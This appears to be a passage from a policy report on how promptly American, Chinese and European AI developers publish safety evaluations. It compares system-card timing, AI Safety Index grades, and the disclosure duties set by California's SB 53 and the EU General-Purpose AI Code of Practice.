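| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | 14 May 2025 | 30 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 |

Each of the three 2026 flagship models came with a safety document on the day of release, which supports the contrast drawn in the press. The documents vary greatly in depth. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 runs to more than 200 pages, while Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro is short and mostly summarizes its findings.

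They also divide the risks differently. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The last overlaps with loss of control, but a model could be poor at AI research and still resist being shut down. A strict reader could therefore question whether the card covers all three risks that SemiAnalysis looked for in Chinese releases.

Later American launches are harder to date. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July, after a preview limited to "trusted partners". The US government had asked for the limit so it could assess the model's capabilities. A card published on 9 July would coincide with the public launch but come after the partners had got access.

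Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, counting back from scaling01's statement in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it came out 37 days before Kimi K3. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model, and Anthropic later restored it. A count like SemiAnalysis's would need a rule for whether the model's return was a second launch.

### The exceptions of 2025

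Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model, although anyone could use it. Google published a six-page model card 22 days after the release and a more detailed version after 34 days, on 28 April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a commitment it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

The first card came out three weeks after people began using the model and two months before Google made it generally available on 17 June. Whether it came out before launch depends on which date counts as the launch.

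OpenAI said it would not publish a system card for GPT-4.1 because it wasn't a frontier model. But on 14 May, the day it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it opened a web page with safety scores for several of its models, including GPT-4.1's results on harmful requests and jailbreaks. Software developers had been building on the model since April, so OpenAI published the scores 30 days after they got access.

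xAI released Grok 4 with no system card at all, which drew public criticism from safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The company's model card is dated 20 August, 42 days after the release. That happens to equal the median lag for late Chinese results.

These three cases became known because they were late, so their lags are not evidence of the average American delay. They show that a company can depart from its usual practice when it is under pressure to release a model, or when it decides that a model is experimental or not advanced enough to need a card. Of the four American companies discussed so far, only Anthropic has no exception in the table.

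### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index* (2026) applies the same criteria to five American companies, three Chinese companies and one French company. Seven experts graded them on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The experts could decide how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

Of the six areas, "Risk Assessment" and "Information Sharing" relate most directly to disclosure. "Risk Assessment" includes dangerous-capability evaluations, methods for bringing out a model's full abilities, independent review of safety evaluations, and outside testing before deployment. "Information Sharing" includes whether companies publish the standing instructions they give their models, how they report serious incidents, and whether they have signed the EU code of practice. A third area, "Current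 Harms", relies partly on public safety benchmarks.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Information Sharing | Current Harms | Overall score, out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B- | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | D | C- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D | C- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | D | F | 0.65 |
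| DeepSeek | F | D- | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | D- | F | 0.33 |

The Index supports the contrast between the three leading American companies and the Chinese ones, especially on risk assessment, where all three Chinese companies failed. But the results do not divide simply by country. xAI, which is also American, received the same grade for information sharing as Z.ai and Alibaba and a lower overall score than either, and Mistral, from France, came last.

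The Chinese companies did better on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta and xAI. The institute describes Alibaba's benchmark performance as stronger than expected. This suggests that a model can do reasonably well on outsiders' safety tests even if its developer publishes little about its own tests, although the grade also covers privacy, watermarking and military use.

The Index's grades rest largely on public material, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so a company that tests privately can fail just like one that doesn't test. Companies could supply more information in a survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not respond. Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) attributes the gap between the leaders and the rest in the previous edition partly to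 limited disclosure.

The Information Sharing grade also reflects things that have little to do with test results, such as whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. None of the 37 indicators measures how soon after a release a company publishes its results. The closest one covers outside testing before deployment, but a company could arrange such tests and publish the results months later.

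The evidence also predates GLM-5.3, so Z.ai's failing grade for risk assessment does not reflect the cyber scores the company published in August. Six of SemiAnalysis's nine developers, including ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot, are not in the Index.

The leading American companies may do better because of national rules and habits, or because they have more money and experience. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, raised both possibilities in an interview for Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) and declined to choose between them. xAI's low score is some evidence against nationality as the main cause, but one company is not enough to settle the question.

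### What California requires

American companies published system cards for years before any law required them. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required part of that practice since 1 January 2026.

The law applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

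Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with," deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers can leave safety results out of the report, which must give only the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use, along with a way to contact the developer.

Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful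 human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

These categories broadly match the three risks that SemiAnalysis looked for in frontier releases. A developer can put the summaries in its system card, so a large developer that publishes a full card on launch day will usually meet the requirement.

The law leaves developers much discretion over what they publish. It does not require refusal rates or jailbreak scores. A developer might report only in its summary that a model stayed below the company's own danger threshold, without giving a score, and SemiAnalysis might not count that as a specific result. Developers can also remove information to protect trade secrets or security, though they must generally describe and justify what they removed.

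A developer cannot avoid the duty to publish a report by calling a model experimental or saying that it isn't a frontier model, because California's law defines frontier models by training compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 used more than 10^26 operations. A large developer that released a model trained with that much compute in 2026 without a report would be breaking the law, and California's attorney general could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

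Limited previews may still be a gap. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, but excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the restricted preview of GPT-5.6 was for evaluation. That argument would be weaker if some partners mainly used the model for their own work.

### What the EU code requires

In the EU, developers give the fuller account of a model's risks to officials. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find.

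The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

Signatories promise to prepare a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a model on the EU market. In it, they must explain why they consider the risks acceptable and give their evaluation results, with samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

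Signatories send the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, by the time the model reaches the market. They can take up to 15 more business days if they are acting in good faith and supply an interim report. The AI Office normally receives the report without redactions.

The public may get much less, because signatories must publish a summarized version only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can also remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The code doesn't require the summary to be published by launch day, so a company could meet its duty to the AI Office on time while customers had no safety results at launch.

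In this respect, the EU procedure resembles the Chinese filing procedure, except that the EU report must cover dangerous capabilities. SB 53 is more useful to someone deciding on launch day whether to use a model, because it requires developers to publish by then.

Legal deadlines seem to have influenced companies' published policies. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. But the frameworks describe plans for managing risk, and the institute found that some lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits.

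### Whether the rules reach Chinese developers

Both laws can apply to Chinese companies. SB 53 does not exempt foreign developers, and its definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model, so it covers releasing open weights. The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and its preamble lists direct download as one way of doing so. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's duties unless they pose systemic risk.

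The code binds only its signatories. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but no Chinese developer. A Chinese company with a systemic-risk model would still have to comply with the Act.

Training compute is likely to exclude many Chinese releases. DeepSeek's technical report for DeepSeek-V3 says that the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, a word or part of a word, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb multiplies those two numbers together and then by six:

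6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Newer flagships may be much closer. Alibaba says it trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens, and by the same rule the model would pass the EU threshold if it used at least about 46 billion parameters per token. Alibaba has not published how many it uses. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold.

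California's requirements also depend on whether a developer earns more than $500 million a year. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu all earn far more than that, so they would have to publish summaries of their risk assessments if they deployed a frontier model there. Z.ai had revenue of only about $43 million in 2024, and MiniMax about $31 million. Unless their revenue has since grown more than tenfold, they would only have to publish the basic report, with no safety results, even for a model above the compute threshold.

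Enforcement against a foreign developer would be harder than against an American one. California would have an easier case against Alibaba, whose cloud business operates data centres in Silicon Valley, than against a start-up that only posts weights online. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market, but this works less well for open-weight models.
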